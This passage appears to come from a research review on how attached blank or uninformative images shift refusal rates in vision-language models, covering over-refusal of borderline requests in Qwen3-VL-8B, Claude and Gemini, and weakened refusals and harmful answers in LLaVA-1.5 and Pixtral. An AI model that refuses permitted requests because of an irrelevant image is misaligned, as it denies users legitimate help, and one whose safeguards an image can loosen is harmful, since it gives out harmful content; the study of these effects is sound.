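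Another possible cause is the mere mention of an image, such as in text the system adds when a user attaches a file. When no image was attached, a system message mentioning one raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 51% to 59%, which could be due to chance. With that message in place, attaching the canvas raised refusals from 59% to 79%. Twenty requests changed from an answer to a refusal, and none changed the other way.

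Telling a model to ignore the image did not reduce the effect much. Zhang and colleagues added a system message saying that the image was a placeholder with no information about the request, and that the model should respond as if it were not there. With this message, the image raised refusals by 42 points instead of 54 in Claude, 23 instead of 30 in GPT-4o mini, and 17 instead of 23 in Flash-Lite.

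The message had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the canvas alone had not affected. Its refusals rose from 15% to 47%. To find out why, the researchers tried shorter messages with no image attached at all:

| System message | Borderline requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Respond to the text of the request | 24 |
| The same, after a statement that any attached file is an uninformative placeholder | 40 |
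| The same, with "image" instead of "file" | 39 |

A statement about an attachment made this model more cautious even with nothing attached. The word "image" had no special effect. An instruction to ignore the picture can therefore make over-refusal worse, and a developer would need to test such an instruction on each model.

The four commercial models run on their providers' servers, where a separate safety filter could be causing the extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model that they could run both through Amazon's cloud service and on their own server. Refusals rose from 6% to 13% on Amazon's service and from 5% to 12% on their own server, so the hosting made almost no difference. But a 7-point rise is too small to show how much hosting might add to Claude's 51-point rise. Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence that a model can produce a large effect by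 itself, because its refusals rose by about 30 points on the researchers' own server, with no filter. How much the commercial providers' systems add is still unknown.

These controls rely heavily on Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zhang and colleagues chose because it showed the largest effect of five open models. Choosing a model this way tends to exaggerate the effect. However, three separate runs gave rises of 32, 28 and 29 points, so luck in the first run cannot explain it. The results on canvas size, filler text and mentions of an image come only from this model and may not hold for others.

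The samples are also small, at 100 requests per condition, so the tests could miss changes of several points, and the models with no detectable effect may have a modest one. The images were limited to plain canvases, line drawings and captions. Li and colleagues' results suggest this matters, because all ten of their models responded differently to photographs than to blank images, if only slightly.

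### Eight releases with informative images

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared text with images on a wider range of commercial models. Professional testers wrote 363 prompts with images and a text-only equivalent of each. The researchers gave them to two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba, and human annotators rated the answers. The rates of harmful answers for the newer generation were:

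| Model | Text-only (%) | With an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 |

Images made almost no difference to three of these models, and Pixtral Large gave fewer harmful answers with them. None of the images in this study were blank, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the large effects that Zhang and colleagues found. In 211 of the 363 prompts, harmful text came with a harmless picture. In the rest, the image contained written text or was itself harmful. The wording also often differed between the versions with and without an image. For example, one request for a singer's home address refers to a singer like the one in the picture, while the text-only version includes her name. These averages could therefore miss a substantial effect from blank images.

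The prompts also used tactics such as role play and orders not to refuse. On LLaVA-1.5, a blank image had little effect when the text was already a jailbreak prompt, and the same may be true here.

The figures for the older generation are unreliable. The main text says GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4% of text-only prompts and 7% of prompts with images, but the appendix gives 30% and 9%. The main-text figures suggest that images slightly weakened its refusals, while the appendix figures suggest that images strengthened them considerably. Ford and colleagues conclude that older models were more vulnerable to text and that this difference later shrank in most of them, but the first conclusion depends on which figures are correct.

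### Why the direction might differ

No study has established why the same blank image weakens refusal in Pixtral-12B and strengthens it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The explanations below are conjecture, though some evidence is relevant to them.

Developers may have trained newer models to refuse harmful requests that come with images, as VLGuard did for LLaVA-1.5. If a developer's safety data contained many sensitive requests with pictures, a model could learn to refuse more often whenever a picture is present. But VLGuard also made LLaVA refuse more harmless questions that had no image, so its effect was not specific to images.

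The Qwen results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. A blank image raised refusal of borderline requests by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. Alibaba changed the image encoder, the general training data and the safety training between these releases, and any of these changes could have caused the jump to 28 points.

A model's initial caution does not reliably predict whether an image will raise or lower refusal. LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B gave many harmful answers without an image and more with one. Among Li and colleagues' ten models, GLM-4.1V had the lowest text-only refusal rate and the largest fall, but Qwen3-VL-2B had the second-lowest rate and the largest rise. Zhang and colleagues also sorted five open models by a rough rating of their safety training. Four had the same rating, yet their rises on borderline requests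 ranged from zero to 32 points.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a model could reasonably treat an attached image as a sign of risk, but argue that its response should then be the same for every uninformative image. The argument is persuasive for colour, since a black canvas gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite no more information about a request than a white one does. It is weaker for drawings and captions, because a model has to process a picture to determine that it is irrelevant, and a picture with content could in principle have made the request more dangerous.

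In the phishing example from LLaVA-1.5, the blank image removed a warning from a harmful answer. On ten plain requests, a blank image turned Qwen3-VL-8B's harmful answer into a safe one. Its text-only answers to those requests began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway, while its answers with the image contained only a refusal. In both models, the text-only answers mixed caution with harmful content, and the image left only the harmful content in LLaVA-1.5 and only the caution in Qwen3-VL-8B. That would fit an image pushing a model towards either answering or refusing without changing the model's information about the request.

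In Wei and colleagues' account, LLaVA-1.5 still recognises harm, but an image moves its activation towards answering. This account could extend to Qwen3-VL-8B, where the image might move the activation the other way along the same kind of direction. The rival account, that any image makes a request seem safer, is harder to reconcile with models that refuse more when they receive a blank image. It could still be true of LLaVA and Pixtral, but not of vision-language models in general.

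Pixtral-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B are open, so researchers could test this explanation. They would first use text alone to find the direction in each model that runs from refused to answered requests, then measure how far adding a blank image moves the same requests along it. If the explanation is right, the blank image should move requests towards answering in Pixtral and towards refusal in Qwen.
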